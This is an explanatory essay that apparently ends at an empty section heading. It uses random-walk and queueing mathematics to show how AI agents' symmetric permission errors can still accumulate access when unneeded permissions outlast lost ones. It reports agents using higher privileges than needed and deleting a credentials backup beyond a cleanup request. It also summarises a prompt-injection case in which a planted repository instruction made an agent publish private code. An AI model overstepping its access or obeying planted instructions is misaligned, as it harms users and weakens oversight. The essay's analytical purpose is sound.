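# When Random Gains and Losses Add Up to Accumulation: Symmetric Errors and Unequal Persistence

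## The question and the ideas it rests on

An AI agent is a language model that has tools and credentials and chooses its own steps to carry out a task. Suppose a company uses one to look after its software. For each job, the agent obtains the permissions it needs, such as the right to read one code repository or write to another, and it should give them back when the job is over. In about one job in twenty, it mistakenly keeps a permission it no longer needs, and in about one job in twenty, it mistakenly gives up a permission it will need again. Neither kind of mistake is part of a plan. After a thousand jobs, the agent will have made about fifty mistakes of each kind. Will it have more access than when it began?

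An agent that makes fifty mistakes that add a permission and fifty that remove one can still end up with more access, because the two kinds of mistake don't last equally long. If a missing permission stops the next job, somebody will probably restore it the same day, whereas an unneeded permission gets in nobody's way and may stay for years. The losses are reversed while the gains remain, so the agent's access grows although nothing in the agent favours growth. The same reasoning applies to money, staff or anything else that comes and goes by accident, and physicists, evolutionary biologists and economists have all worked on versions of it.

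In practice, AI agents are sometimes given too much access and sometimes too little. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes a coding assistant that holds a common type of access token for GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. The assistant needs only two read-only tools to summarise the open issues of one repository, but the token gives it about forty tools, sixteen of which can write, in every repository that its user can reach. A token narrow enough for this task would fail on the next one, repairing a broken build, which requires write access. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) reports that leading models made both kinds of mistake on AuthBench, a test of whether a model can work out in advance what access a task requires. They withheld access that the task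 needed and granted access that it did not. Agents also delete means of access. In one case in *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026), four coding agents were casually asked to clean up a folder of five files, two of which were rubbish, and three of the agents also deleted a backup of login credentials.

### Power-seeking with and without a plan

Unplanned growth of this kind matters to the debate about AI risk because the best-known argument that AI agents will gather power assumes that they have a plan. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) argues that even systems with harmless goals need careful design, because any sufficiently advanced system will have certain tendencies unless its designers counteract them. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) develops the underlying idea into the instrumental convergence thesis. Some things, including continued existence, better technology and more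 resources, improve an agent's chances of reaching almost any final goal, and many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. Giving an agent a modest goal may not prevent this. An agent that wants only to make 32 paperclips could, after making them, use more resources to check repeatedly that there are 32, as long as checking didn't require it to give up anything it cared about.

The argument is that more power helps with nearly everything, so an agent that reliably chooses what helps will keep choosing more power. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) spells out "reliably" by assuming that the agent maximises expected utility, meaning that it assigns a number to every possible outcome and always follows the strategy with the highest probability-weighted average. He concedes that this is a substantive assumption. He also notes that getting from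 this tendency to catastrophe requires two more premises, that developers cannot be confident before deployment that they have trained the tendency out, and that a superhuman agent which valued power would be a catastrophic danger. The philosophers Gallow and Thorstad doubt that anyone has properly supported even the claim that agents will tend to seek power. Tarsney finds at least an element of truth in that claim, but considers the existing theorems on power-seeking too narrow to establish it in general.

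In this story, the gains add up because the agent is consistent. All its choices serve one ranking of outcomes, so it does not throw away what it has acquired unless the ranking favors doing so. Without that consistency, it no longer follows that the gains will accumulate.

Sohl-Dickstein (2023) proposed a "hot mess theory of intelligence", which holds that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently. Coherent behaviour here means behaviour that fits the pursuit of a single fixed set of goals. He reasoned that acting only to serve one well-defined goal is an extremely strong constraint, which should become harder to satisfy as a system grows more complex. People, for example, are intelligent but prone to sabotaging their own projects. If capable AI systems turn out the same way, their failures will look more like industrial accidents than like a sustained attempt to gain control.

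To test the idea, Sohl-Dickstein recruited 14 acquaintances with backgrounds in neuroscience or machine learning. Some listed a total of 60 entities (AI models, organisms, well-known people and institutions), five others ranked them by intelligence, and another six ranked them by coherence. Among living creatures, organisations and AI models alike, the entities ranked higher for intelligence tended to be ranked lower for coherence. This evidence is thin, as Sohl-Dickstein makes clear in the essay. The raters agreed fairly well about intelligence but differed wildly about coherence, and a crow may look less coherent than a sea anemone merely because its aims are harder to guess. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) has since provided direct measurements, which showed that models' errors become less consistent the longer the models reason, though model size had no uniform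 effect.

Critics of the essay argued that the survey had too few raters and that people may call a thing coherent simply because its behaviour is easy to describe. Their stronger objection, which holds even if the survey was right, is that an agent does not need extraordinary coherence to be dangerous. Humans are inconsistent and still decide the fate of every other large animal, and legislatures contradict themselves and still pass laws that bind everyone. On this view, the danger depends on how much a system influences its surroundings, and a very capable system with mediocre consistency may have a great deal of influence. The critics add that developers and customers will favour systems that get things done, which selects for capability and coherence together. Sohl-Dickstein had partly conceded the point by suggesting that an agent's effective capability is roughly its total capability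 multiplied by the fraction that it applies coherently. If total capability rises tenfold while that fraction falls from 80 to 40 per cent, the agent is still five times as effective as before.

The critics seem to be right that an incoherent agent can be dangerous. But the agents they have in mind still push in some direction, if clumsily. The software agent with its fifty mistakes each way does not push towards more access, and the reply does not settle its case. The essay does not settle it either, because it treats self-undermining behaviour as a reason to expect little accumulation without following what happens to each gain and loss afterwards.

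### Stock, errors, drift and persistence

An agent's *stock* is the amount of some resource, permission or other means of action that it holds at a given time. If the software agent can read twelve repositories and write to three, and each of these rights counts as one unit, its stock is fifteen. An *acquisitive act* raises the stock by one unit and a *relinquishing act* lowers it by one. Obtaining the right to write to a fourth repository is acquisitive, and deleting the only key to one of the three is relinquishing. Failing to hand back a permission also counts as acquisitive, because the agent ends the job with one unit more than it should have. The puzzle concerns mistaken acts, since many acts of both kinds are correct and a stock that rises because the work has grown is not puzzling.

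*Symmetric errors* are mistaken acquisitive and relinquishing acts that are equally frequent and equally large when the agent makes them. For example, an agent's errors are symmetric if each week it wrongly keeps write access to one repository and wrongly drops write access to another. They are not symmetric if each week it wrongly keeps administrator rights and wrongly drops the right to read a calendar, because the first error is much larger.

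Now let an agent begin with 400 permissions and make nothing but symmetric errors, each as likely to add a permission as to remove one, and let every error stand. Its stock then follows a *random walk*, a path made up of independent random steps. After n errors the stock is

S(n) = S(0) + X₁ + X₂ + … + Xₙ,

where S(0) is 400 and each X is +1 or −1 with probability one half. Two different facts about S(n) matter. Its *average*, taken over many agents of the same kind, stays at 400 however long they run. Its *spread*, the typical distance of an individual agent from that average, widens: the standard deviation, which is the usual measure, equals the square root of n. After 100 errors it is 10, and nearly three-quarters of the agents will be within ten permissions of where they started. After 10,000 errors it is 100. Some agents will by then hold far more than 400 permissions and others far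 fewer, by luck alone, with the average exactly where it was.

*Drift* is a change in the average that grows in proportion to time. Suppose that 51 errors in every 100 add a permission and 49 remove one. The expected gain is then two permissions per 100 errors, which is too small to notice against a spread of 10. After 10,000 errors, the expected gain is 200 and the spread is only about 100. Even a slight drift eventually overtakes the spread, because the expected gain grows with n and the spread grows with the square root of n.

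Sohl-Dickstein framed his hypothesis in the related terms of bias and variance. A model's behaviour may depart from what people want in a consistent direction (bias), or it may vary unpredictably (variance). In the usual story about misaligned superintelligence, bias dominates, whereas the hot mess theory predicts that variance will. In the 51-to-49 example, the bias is in the acts themselves, and anyone who recorded enough of them would find it.

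*Persistence* can produce drift without any such bias. The persistence of an act is how long its effect lasts before it expires or somebody reverses or compensates for it. A dropped permission that an administrator restores the next morning has a persistence of one day, while an unneeded permission that survives until the annual review may have one of several months. If errors again split exactly evenly, but nobody ever withdraws the permissions the agent wrongly keeps and administrators restore half of those it wrongly drops, every 100 errors leave 50 lasting gains and 25 lasting losses. The agent's average stock of permissions then rises by 25 per 100 errors, or by 2,500 after 10,000 errors. Somebody who studied only the agent's choices would find pure variance, even though its stock climbs steadily, as it could under a consistent preference for access.

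### Three questions to keep apart

A claim that an agent "accumulates power by accident" combines three questions: whether its errors are symmetric when it makes them, whether their effects last equally long, and whether the resulting growth is large enough to be dangerous. Each question needs a different kind of evidence, and answering one does little to answer the others.

Symmetry concerns the number and size of errors at the time they occur. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on 544 simulated tasks, each with three low-privilege tools and three higher-privilege ones. Six of the models used a higher-privilege tool in more than 30 per cent of the tasks while an adequate lower-privilege tool was still available; the most careful stayed below 10 per cent. By design, all six tools could do the job, which suited the study's purpose but left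 the models no way to err by choosing too little privilege. The result therefore shows that overreaching is common, but not how often the same models would underreach if they could. The AuthBench finding and the deleted credentials show that errors in the other direction happen, but neither provides a rate to compare with the 30 per cent. Symmetry is therefore an assumption about real agents, but it is useful because it removes the obvious explanation for growth and leaves only the effect of persistence.

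How long the effects last depends less on the agent than on expiry dates, reviews, complaints and the people who handle them. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes authority as lingering when a temporary permission stays open after the part of the task that justified it has closed. According to Microsoft's *Least privilege for AI agents* (2026), a guide for companies that deploy them, temporary access without an expiry mechanism becomes permanent in practice, and an agent's role widens gradually and quietly, with little later review. Drawing on earlier research on access control, Parkinson and colleagues add that excess authority persists because its holders never use most of it. These points all concern gains, but a comparison also needs the lifetime of losses, and Microsoft's guide offers practical experience without measuring either. Asymmetric errors also need not accumulate,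 because if every permission expires at the end of the job for which the agent obtained it, even an agent that errs upward nine times in ten carries no permissions over to the next job.

Finally, an agent with more access rights is not necessarily more dangerous. It might collect hundreds of rights to read public calendars without becoming a greater threat, while a single administrator password could make it much more dangerous. Combinations also matter. Parkinson and colleagues cite the hazard of an agent having private data, untrusted content and a channel to the outside world all at once, even though each may be harmless alone. They also cite a report of a malicious instruction, planted in a public repository, that led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish them. This required no ambition on the agent's part, because it already had access that its task did not require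 and an outsider exploited it. Accidental accumulation can therefore do real damage even at a small scale. But a leaked repository is far less serious than the loss of human control that Bostrom and Tarsney discuss. For accumulation to lead to that, an agent would have to keep gaining the kinds of access that matter faster than people revoked them.

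## What it takes for random gains and losses to cancel

One would expect an agent with no settled direction to get nowhere. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, gives the example of two people who want to go to different places and keep taking turns at the wheel. They will make less headway in any direction than either would alone. Similarly, a company that runs through three chief executives with different views of everything might try to expand into textiles one week and cut everything outside its main business the next. Much of the effort goes into undoing earlier effort, even if nobody intends to thwart anyone else. By the same reasoning, if an agent sometimes acquires things and sometimes gives them up, without preferring either, its stock should stay near its starting level.

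In *Agency and Coherence*, Udell imagines replicators, creatures that copy themselves and have randomly assigned reflexes for turning one situation into another. Some go in circles, turning A into B, B into C and C back into A. The coherent ones never "double back" on a change they have already made, so they reach any particular situation more reliably, and selection favours them whenever that situation helps them reproduce.

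An agent with circular preferences can also lose money. Grace's later summary for the research group AI Impacts, *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), describes someone who prefers an apple to a pear, a pear to a quince and a quince to an apple, and who will pay a little for each improvement. Starting with an apple, they pay to swap it for a quince, then to swap the quince for a pear, and then to get the apple back. Udell expects coherent agents to seek out such people and profit from them. If that is right, an inconsistent agent should end up with no more than it began with, and quite possibly less.

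Grace claims only that the two drivers are less effective, and how much less depends on where they want to go. If one wants to go north and the other south, and each drives for half the time at the same speed, the car ends up where it started. But if the second driver wants to go east, 100 kilometres of driving leave the car 50 kilometres north and 50 kilometres east, about 71 kilometres from its start in a straight line. A commenter on Udell's essay adds that every real agent has some chance of error at each step, so coherence is a matter of degree. An agent with a 1% chance of error at each step will more likely than not have erred by its 69th step. Yet if each error takes it one step backwards, it will typically be about 98 steps ahead after a hundred. Inconsistency wipes out progress entirely only when the opposing movements match. The car example also depends on the car staying where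 each driver leaves it. If it were on a hill with a bad handbrake, it could roll between turns, and equal driving in opposite directions would not cancel out.

### Six premises

A quartermaster keeps a camp's stores, including 400 blankets, and occasionally orders a blanket the camp does not need or gives away one it does. For these mistakes to cancel, they must be equally frequent and equally large in both directions. They must also last equally long, unlike the software agent's mistakes with its permissions. The stock must have no limits, because a quartermaster with no blankets left can still order one but cannot give one away. The units must be interchangeable, since an extra lamp does not make up for a missing blanket. The rate and size of the mistakes must also not depend on the stock, as they would if a full store made the quartermaster careless.

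There is very little tolerance in the first of these. Border (2021), in *Simple Random Walk*, a set of lecture notes based on William Feller's classic textbook, works out the chance that a stock which has risen m units above its starting level will ever come back down to it. If each mistake is a gain with probability p, and p is greater than one half, the chance is

((1 − p)/p)ᵐ.

With 51 gains to every 49 losses, a quartermaster who is 10 blankets ahead has a 67 per cent chance of ever returning to the original 400, and one who is 100 ahead has less than a 2 per cent chance. With an exactly even split, the chance is 100 per cent however far ahead he is. Unequal sizes matter in the same way as unequal frequencies. If mistaken orders and mistaken gifts are equally common, but each order brings in two blankets and each gift removes one, the store gains an average of one blanket for every two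 mistakes.

### What a fair walk does

If all six premises hold and the mistakes are independent, the stock follows the random walk described earlier, with steps X₁, X₂ and so on that are each equally likely to be +1 or −1. Whether these steps "cancel" depends on what the word means.

They cancel on average, since each X averages zero and so does any sum of them. They also cancel as a proportion: the excess of one kind of mistake over the other, divided by the number of mistakes, shrinks towards zero as the mistakes mount up. But the excess itself keeps growing. To see why, square the sum. It breaks up into n squares, each of which equals 1, and a large number of cross-products such as X₁X₂. If the mistakes are independent, each cross-product is as likely to be −1 as +1 and averages zero. What remains is n, which is why the standard deviation is √n. The plain average of the distance from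 the start, ignoring its direction, is slightly smaller. MathWorld's *1-Dimensional Random Walk* derives it by summing over all possible walks and finds that for large n it approaches

√(2n/π).

This gives about 8 blankets after 100 mistakes and about 80 after 10,000. The imbalance grows tenfold in blankets but falls from 8 per cent of the mistakes to 0.8 per cent. Exact cancellation at any given moment becomes rare. After 10,000 mistakes, the chance that the store holds exactly 400 blankets is about 0.8 per cent.

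A weaker meaning of "cancel" is that the stock eventually returns to its starting level. A fair walk does this with probability 1, and half of all walks return after two steps. Border's notes prove the first claim using the fact that, for even n, the chance that a walk has not returned by step n equals the chance that it is at its starting level on step n. That chance is about 8 per cent at step 100 and 0.8 per cent at step 10,000, and it falls towards zero, so the chance of never returning is zero.

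Yet a few absences are so long that the average waiting time is infinite, even though most are short. Border gives another result from Feller that helps explain why. Before it first returns, the walk visits any other given level once on average, whether that level is 5 units up or 5,000. There are infinitely many levels, so these expected visits add up to an infinite expected absence.

The certainty of return also offers limited reassurance, because a fair walk that is sure to come back to 400 blankets is equally sure to reach every other level at some point, including 1,400. It is also sure to reach zero, where the assumption that the stock has no limits fails.

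How long, then, does a typical walk spend on one side of its start? Most people would guess that a fair walk divides its time about evenly. Grinstead and Snell, in LibreTexts' *Arc Sine Laws*, prove that an even division is the least likely outcome and that spending the whole time on one side is the most likely. For a long walk, the chance that it spends no more than a fraction x of its time above the start is

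(2/π) arcsin √x.

This formula, called the arcsine law, implies that about 41 per cent of fair walks spend at least nine-tenths of their time on one side, and only about 13 per cent divide their time more evenly than 60 to 40. Grinstead and Snell also simulated 10,000 games of 40 coin tosses each, and the players' times in the lead followed the same U-shaped curve. The time of a walk's last return to its starting level follows the same law. Half of all walks do not touch that level in the second half of their history, however long it is, and about a fifth do not touch it in the last nine-tenths.

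About one honest and unbiased quartermaster in five would have books showing more than the original 400 blankets in store for nine of the past ten years. A long run above that level is therefore weak evidence of drift or hoarding. The individual orders and gifts are much better evidence, because a persistent excess of one kind does not shrink as a proportion of the total as more are recorded.

### Several kinds of resource

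Suppose the store holds tents and lamps as well as blankets, and each mistake adds or removes one blanket, one tent or one lamp, with all six possibilities equally likely. The stock now moves in three dimensions. Do the numbers of blankets, tents and lamps ever all return to their original values at the same time?

In 1921 the mathematician George Pólya proved that a fair walk on a grid is certain to return to its start in one or two dimensions but may never return in three or more. The difference comes from how fast the chance of being at the start declines. After n steps, this chance is roughly proportional to 1/√n in one dimension, 1/n in two and 1/n^(3/2) in three. Adding the chances over all steps gives the expected number of visits to the start, which is infinite in one and two dimensions but 1.516 in three, counting the departure as the first visit. If the chance of returning is p,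 the expected number of visits is 1/(1 − p), so p is about 0.34 in three dimensions. MathWorld's *Pólya's Random Walk Constants* gives 0.19 for four dimensions and 0.07 for eight.

None of this creates drift. The average numbers of blankets, tents and lamps stay the same, and the count of each article keeps returning to its original value. But the three counts may never again all be right on the same day. The total number of articles is also certain to return to its original value, because each mistake raises or lowers it by one. The quartermaster may therefore have the original total, but with forty lamps too many and forty blankets too few.

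Whether that counts as cancellation depends on whether the camp can exchange lamps for blankets. If it can swap them one for one, only the total matters and the problem has one dimension. Money comes close to this, because one pound replaces another. Keys, skills, contacts and legal permissions are much further from it, because a surplus of one seldom makes up for a lack of another. An agent whose errors affect many such things should not expect later errors to correct earlier ones, even if the errors are perfectly symmetric.

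### Equal percentages are not equal amounts

Many stocks, especially money, change in proportion to their size. In *Evaluating gambles using dynamics*, Peters and Gell-Mann (2014) call repeated changes of a fixed amount additive and those of a fixed percentage multiplicative. The additive model unrealistically treats a millionaire and a pauper as equally likely to gain $10,000, while the multiplicative model treats them as equally likely to gain 1 per cent.

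If £100 rises by 10 per cent and then falls by 10 per cent, it goes to £110 and then to £99. The order makes no difference, because the two changes multiply the sum by 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99. Fifty such rises and fifty such falls multiply it by 0.99⁵⁰, which leaves £60.50. About two-fifths of the money is lost, even though the gains and losses were equal in number and percentage.

The average, however, is still £100 after any number of changes, because each change is equally likely to multiply the money by 1.1 or 0.9. A small number of very lucky holders keep the average up while most people lose. After 100 changes, about 31 per cent of holders have at least what they started with. After 1,000, only about 5 per cent do, and the typical holder has less than £1. Peters and Gell-Mann say that fluctuations reduce growth over time even when they don't change the expected value. They argue that someone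 with only one life should care about the growth rate rather than an average across other people's outcomes.

When changes are random and proportional, no choice of percentages can keep both the average and the typical outcome unchanged. A rise of 10 per cent followed by a fall of 9.09 per cent returns £100 to £100. But if rises and falls of these sizes are equally likely, the average grows by 0.45 per cent at each change and reaches about £157 after a hundred changes. In Scientific American's *Is Inequality Inevitable?* (2019), the mathematician Bruce Boghosian uses figures between equal percentages and percentages that cancel, with a coin toss deciding between a rise of 20 per cent and a fall of 17 per cent. A player with $100 on the table expects to gain $1.50 on the first toss, but five wins and five losses leave $98.02.

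"Equally large" therefore does not fully describe errors in a growing or shrinking stock. If gains and losses are equal in percentage, the typical holder's stock shrinks over time while the average stays the same. If a gain followed by an equal loss restores the original sum, the typical holder's stock stays the same and the average rises over time. The average may then have risen only because a few holders did extremely well.

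### Many agents making the same mistakes

Suppose 1,000 camps each have a quartermaster who makes 10,000 fair mistakes about blankets. The change in each camp's store has a standard deviation of 100 blankets. If the quartermasters err independently, surpluses in some camps largely offset shortages in others, and the average change per camp has a standard deviation of only about 3 blankets. The total change across all the camps has a standard deviation of about 3,200 blankets, which is far larger than that of any single camp but small for 1,000 camps combined.

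If all the quartermasters follow the same faulty manual, they will tend to over-order in the same weeks and to give too much away in the same weeks. The cross-products that vanished from the square of the sum no longer average zero. For N agents whose changes have the same variance σ² and a correlation of ρ between any two of them, the variance of the average is

(σ²/N) × (1 + (N − 1)ρ).

When ρ is zero, this is σ²/N, which shrinks towards zero as the number of agents grows. When ρ is positive, the variance levels off at ρσ², so adding agents beyond a certain point hardly reduces it. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) uses the formula to explain why a majority vote among many language models may be no more reliable than a vote among a few. The same relationship can be expressed as an effective number of independent agents, N/(1 + (N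 − 1)ρ), which *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) traces to work on jury voting by Boland (1989) and Ladha (1992).

Copies of one AI model tend to make the same errors. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) compared which of 50 forecasting questions different agents got wrong. Between agents that ran on the same model, the correlation of errors was 0.68, which made ten agents equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. Using different models helped only somewhat, since the correlation was still 0.40 and ten agents were equivalent to about 2.2 independent forecasters. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found much the same in panels of models that judged how two sentences were logically related. The last four of the nine judges together added 0.22 of an independent vote, and at that level of correlation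 a panel of any size would be equivalent to at most about 2.6 independent votes.

With a correlation of 0.68 between the quartermasters, the standard deviation of the average change per camp would be about 82 blankets instead of 3. But this correlation does not transfer directly to gains and losses of a stock. If one agent took too much and another gave up too much on the same occasion, a measure of whether each was right or wrong would record agreement. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) uses a more relevant measure, how often two models choose the same answer when both are wrong. None of these studies counted mistaken acquisitions and relinquishments.

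Researchers also disagree about what such correlations mean. Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, points out that any claim that models agree too much depends on an assumption about how much independent models would agree. Many models get the same hard questions wrong, so an analyst who allows for difficulty will find less excess agreement than one who does not. *Multi-agent Scaling* likewise attributes the correlation between samples from one model to some questions being harder than others. This matters a good deal for deciding whether models think too much alike, but very little for the size of a combined stock. If an awkward situation leads a thousand agents to take one unit too much each, the total rises by a thousand units, whether they share a quirk or any reasonable agent would have made the same mistake.

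Symmetric errors do not produce drift, even when agents share them. A thousand copies are as likely to end up 82 units below their starting level as 82 above it, so the expected change is zero. But shared errors do not average out across the copies. An operator with a thousand independent agents can be fairly sure that the average holding will stay close to its starting level, while an operator with a thousand copies is not much safer than one with a single agent.

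### When the total is fixed

The quartermasters' surplus blankets come from outside the camps, so no camp loses when another gains. In many other settings, one party's mistaken gain is another's mistaken loss. The physicist Anirban Chakraborti introduced a simple model of such a setting, the yard-sale model, in 2002.

*A new probabilistic analysis of the yard-sale model* (Börgers and Greengard, 2023) describes identical agents who share a fixed total of wealth. At each step, two agents picked at random trade and make a mistake about the price, so one overpays. The amount at stake is a fraction of the poorer agent's wealth, and a fair coin decides who benefits. Each agent's expected wealth therefore stays the same at every trade, yet with probability one, a single agent ends up with everything. Each agent's chance of being that one equals its initial share of the wealth.

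The proof measures concentration by the sum of the squares of each agent's share of the total. This sum is small when many agents have similar shares and reaches its maximum of 1 when one agent has everything. If two agents each have half of the wealth and a tenth of the total changes hands, the sum rises from 0.50 to 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, whoever wins the coin toss. If they start with unequal shares, the sum may rise or fall, but on average it rises by twice the square of the share at stake. Because the sum can never exceed 1, the average rise must shrink toward zero, and so must the stakes. The stakes are fractions of the poorer trader's wealth, so the poorer trader in every possible pair must end up with practically nothing, which leaves only one agent with any significant wealth.

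The total remains fixed throughout. If ten agents begin with equal shares, each has one chance in ten of ending up with the whole and nine chances in ten of ending up with nothing, so its expected share is still one-tenth. The winner followed the same unbiased rules as the nine losers, even though its history looks like relentless accumulation. Börgers and Greengard note that an agent that risks a smaller fraction of its wealth in each trade is neither more nor less likely to end up with everything.

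The outcome depends heavily on how the stake is set. *On the Statistical Physics of Wealth Distribution* (2025) compares the yard-sale rule with one under which the payer, whether rich or poor, hands over a fraction of their own wealth. Under that rule, the rich risk much more in a trade than the poor, and wealth settles into a stable distribution instead of ending up with one owner. According to the review, no rich trader out for profit would accept such terms. Under the yard-sale rule, a poor trader can never win much from a rich one, and after a run of losses has less and less to recover with.

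Redistribution also prevents the collapse. If at every step each agent pays in a fixed fraction of its wealth and receives an equal share of the proceeds, no agent's wealth can fall below that fraction of the average wealth. Any fraction above zero is enough to stop one agent from owning everything, though great inequality may remain. But if the coin favours the wealthier trader strongly enough relative to the rate of redistribution, a vanishingly small part of the population ends up with a substantial part of the wealth.

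Boghosian and colleagues added redistribution, an advantage for the rich and the possibility of debt to the basic model. They fitted it to three decades of data on wealth in the United States, with an error of less than a sixth of a per cent. Boghosian concludes that luck matters much more than people usually suppose, and that the common belief in the virtue of the wealthy is unjustified. The fit only partly supports the first conclusion. It shows that chance exchanges, together with three adjustable quantities, can reproduce the overall shape of the distribution, but other processes might reproduce it too. It is little evidence of how any particular person became rich, and Boghosian accepts that people's positions in the distribution correlate somewhat with cleverness and hard work.

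## Unequal persistence: steady growth or a plateau

In the fair walk, every mistake is permanent. Suppose instead that the quartermaster still errs equally often in both directions, by one blanket each time, but other people correct some of his mistakes and replace missing blankets more readily than they send back spare ones. His stock may then grow without limit or level off, depending on whether some gains last for ever or only for a long time.

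### Mistakes that nobody reverses

Let mistaken gains arrive at an average rate of λ a week and mistaken losses at the same rate. Nobody ever reverses a fraction p_G of the gains or a fraction p_L of the losses; these are the *permanent fractions*. If the camp reverses all the other mistakes at once, then over t weeks an average of λp_G t gains and λp_L t losses survive, and the expected stock is

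E[S(t)] = S(0) + λ(p_G − p_L)t.

The stock drifts by λ(p_G − p_L) blankets a week, upwards if gains are more often permanent and downwards if losses are.

Suppose a camp makes 1,000 independent mistakes, each as likely to be a gain of one blanket as a loss, and reverses 10 per cent of the gains and 40 per cent of the losses. On average, 450 gains and 300 losses remain, so the store ends up with 150 extra blankets. Each mistake has a 0.45 probability of adding a lasting blanket and a 0.30 probability of removing one, so its average effect is 0.15 and its variance is 0.75 − 0.15², or 0.7275. Over 1,000 mistakes the variance is 727.5 and the standard deviation is about 27, which puts a store with no extra blankets more than five standard deviations below the average.

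Early on, the drift is much harder to see. After n mistakes, the expected gain is 0.15n and the standard deviation is about 0.85√n, so the two are equal at about n = 32. At that point, nearly one camp in five would still have no more blankets than it started with, compared with only about one in a thousand after 300 mistakes.

More thorough correction slows this growth without ending it. If the camp reversed 90 per cent of the mistaken gains and 95 per cent of the mistaken losses, 75 of every 1,000 mistakes would remain uncorrected, 50 of them gains and 25 losses. The store would still grow by 25 blankets per 1,000 mistakes, and the drift would exceed the spread after about 120 mistakes.

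A bias in the mistakes themselves could offset the drift. With the original figures, the quartermaster would have to give away three blankets in error for every two he ordered in error, since 60 per cent of three and 90 per cent of two are both 1.8. The store would then hold level, although an auditor who read only his orders and gifts would conclude that he was running it down.

### When every effect lapses

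Now suppose no mistake is permanent. Surplus blankets wear out or go back to the depot after an average of τ_G weeks, and the camp replaces missing ones after an average of τ_L weeks. The stock at any moment is the original 400, plus the surplus blankets still in the store, minus the missing ones not yet replaced.

A theorem about queues gives the average number of each. According to Little's law, which the operations researcher John Little published in 1961, the average number of items in a system equals the rate at which they arrive multiplied by the average time each one spends there:

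L = λW.

Little (2011) gives a three-line proof in *Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary*. In the store example, a clerk could count the surplus blankets every week for a year that begins and ends with none, then add up the 52 counts to get a total in blanket-weeks. Dividing that total by 52 gives the average number of surplus blankets in the store, and dividing it by the number of surplus blankets that passed through gives the average time each one stayed. Because both averages come from the same total, the average number in the store must equal the average stay in weeks multiplied by the number of arrivals per week. Little explains that a person standing in a queue adds to the head count and to the total waiting time at once.

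The law asks for very little. The long-run arrival rate and the average stay must exist and be finite, but the orders may come in bursts and the blankets may leave in any sequence. It also holds separately for different classes of item, as Little shows, so one can apply it first to the surplus blankets and then to the missing ones. The average stock settles at

S(0) + λ(τ_G − τ_L).

The store has 10 mistaken gains and 10 mistaken losses a week, and a gain lasts 20 weeks on average while a loss lasts 2. It will therefore hold an average of 200 surplus blankets and lack 20, so its stock settles at 580, which is 180 above its start. Growth stops because 200 surplus blankets that stay for an average of 20 weeks leave at a rate of 10 a week, as fast as new ones arrive. This raised but stable level is a *plateau*. Unequal lifetimes alone are therefore not enough to cause endless drift.

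Both results follow from one formula. Let P_G(s) be the chance that a gain is still in effect s weeks after the quartermaster made it, and P_L(s) the same chance for a loss. To find the expected number of surplus blankets at time t, one adds up the mistakes of every age, each weighted by its chance of having survived that long. Resnick and Rootzén (2000), in *Self-Similar Communication Models and Very Heavy Tails*, use this sum to count the transmissions in progress on a computer network. Subtracting the losses from the gains gives

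E[S(t)] − S(0) = λ ∫₀ᵗ (P_G(s) − P_L(s)) ds.

If the two chances level off at p_G and p_L, the integral eventually grows by p_G − p_L every week, so the stock drifts. If both chances fall to zero fast enough, the area under each curve is finite and equals the mean lifetime, so the stock settles at the plateau.

A camp may combine steady growth and a plateau. Suppose that one surplus blanket in a hundred stays forever and the other figures remain the same. The store first climbs by about 178 blankets, as before, but it also grows by one blanket every ten weeks. This steady growth would take about 34 years to add another 178 blankets. The permanent share therefore determines growth in the long run but makes little difference to a camp that closes after five years.

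### Telling a plateau from a drift

Steady growth and growth that will level off look much the same during the climb. If every surplus blanket stays for exactly 20 weeks and every missing one takes exactly 2 weeks to replace, the average stock stays level for 2 weeks, then rises by 10 blankets a week until week 20, when the rise stops abruptly. Anyone who kept records only from week 3 to week 19 would see a straight line and might well project it for years ahead.

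How long the climb takes depends on how much the lifetimes vary. Sonenberg, Volodina and colleagues (2023), in *Using infinite server queues with partial information for occupancy prediction*, use the same kind of model for the prisons of England and Wales, which cannot turn new arrivals away. With a constant arrival rate, the eventual number of prisoners depends only on that rate and the average stay. The approach to it is slower if a few people stay very long. The average time taken by the rise is

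½τ(1 + c²),

where τ is the mean lifetime and c is the standard deviation of the lifetimes divided by their mean. When every surplus blanket stays for exactly 20 weeks, c is zero and the average time is 10 weeks. But suppose that nine surplus blankets in ten leave after one week and the tenth stays for 191. The mean is still 20 weeks and the plateau still 180, yet the average time of the rise is now about 91 weeks. After a year the store would be only 41 blankets up, and it would go on gaining one a week until well into its fourth year. Most of its surplus at that stage would consist of the rare blankets that nobody sends back, even though a typical mistake was gone within days.

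The spread of the stock is a second sign, because it stays constant on the plateau but keeps widening if the stock drifts. If mistakes arrive independently and at a constant average rate, the number of surplus blankets and the number of missing ones each follow a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. On the plateau, the variance of the stock is therefore 200 + 20 = 220, and the standard deviation is about 15 blankets every year.

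Gains and losses also cancel more completely when their lifetimes are finite and equal. If surplus and missing blankets both last 20 weeks on average, the store stays at an average of 400 with a standard deviation of 20. In a fair walk with the same 20 mistakes a week, nobody ever corrects the mistakes, so the standard deviation grows from 20 after 20 weeks to about 100 after ten years.

The difference between a plateau and a drift matters most to anyone trying to reduce the stock. On a plateau, halving the number of mistakes in both directions halves the surplus, and if the mistakes end altogether, the surplus gradually disappears. If lifetimes are exponential (a blanket is equally likely to leave in any week, whatever its age), 180 surplus blankets fall to about 15 within a year after the mistakes end. In a drifting camp, ending the mistakes stops the growth, but the blankets already accumulated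 remain.

### Gains that lapse more and more slowly

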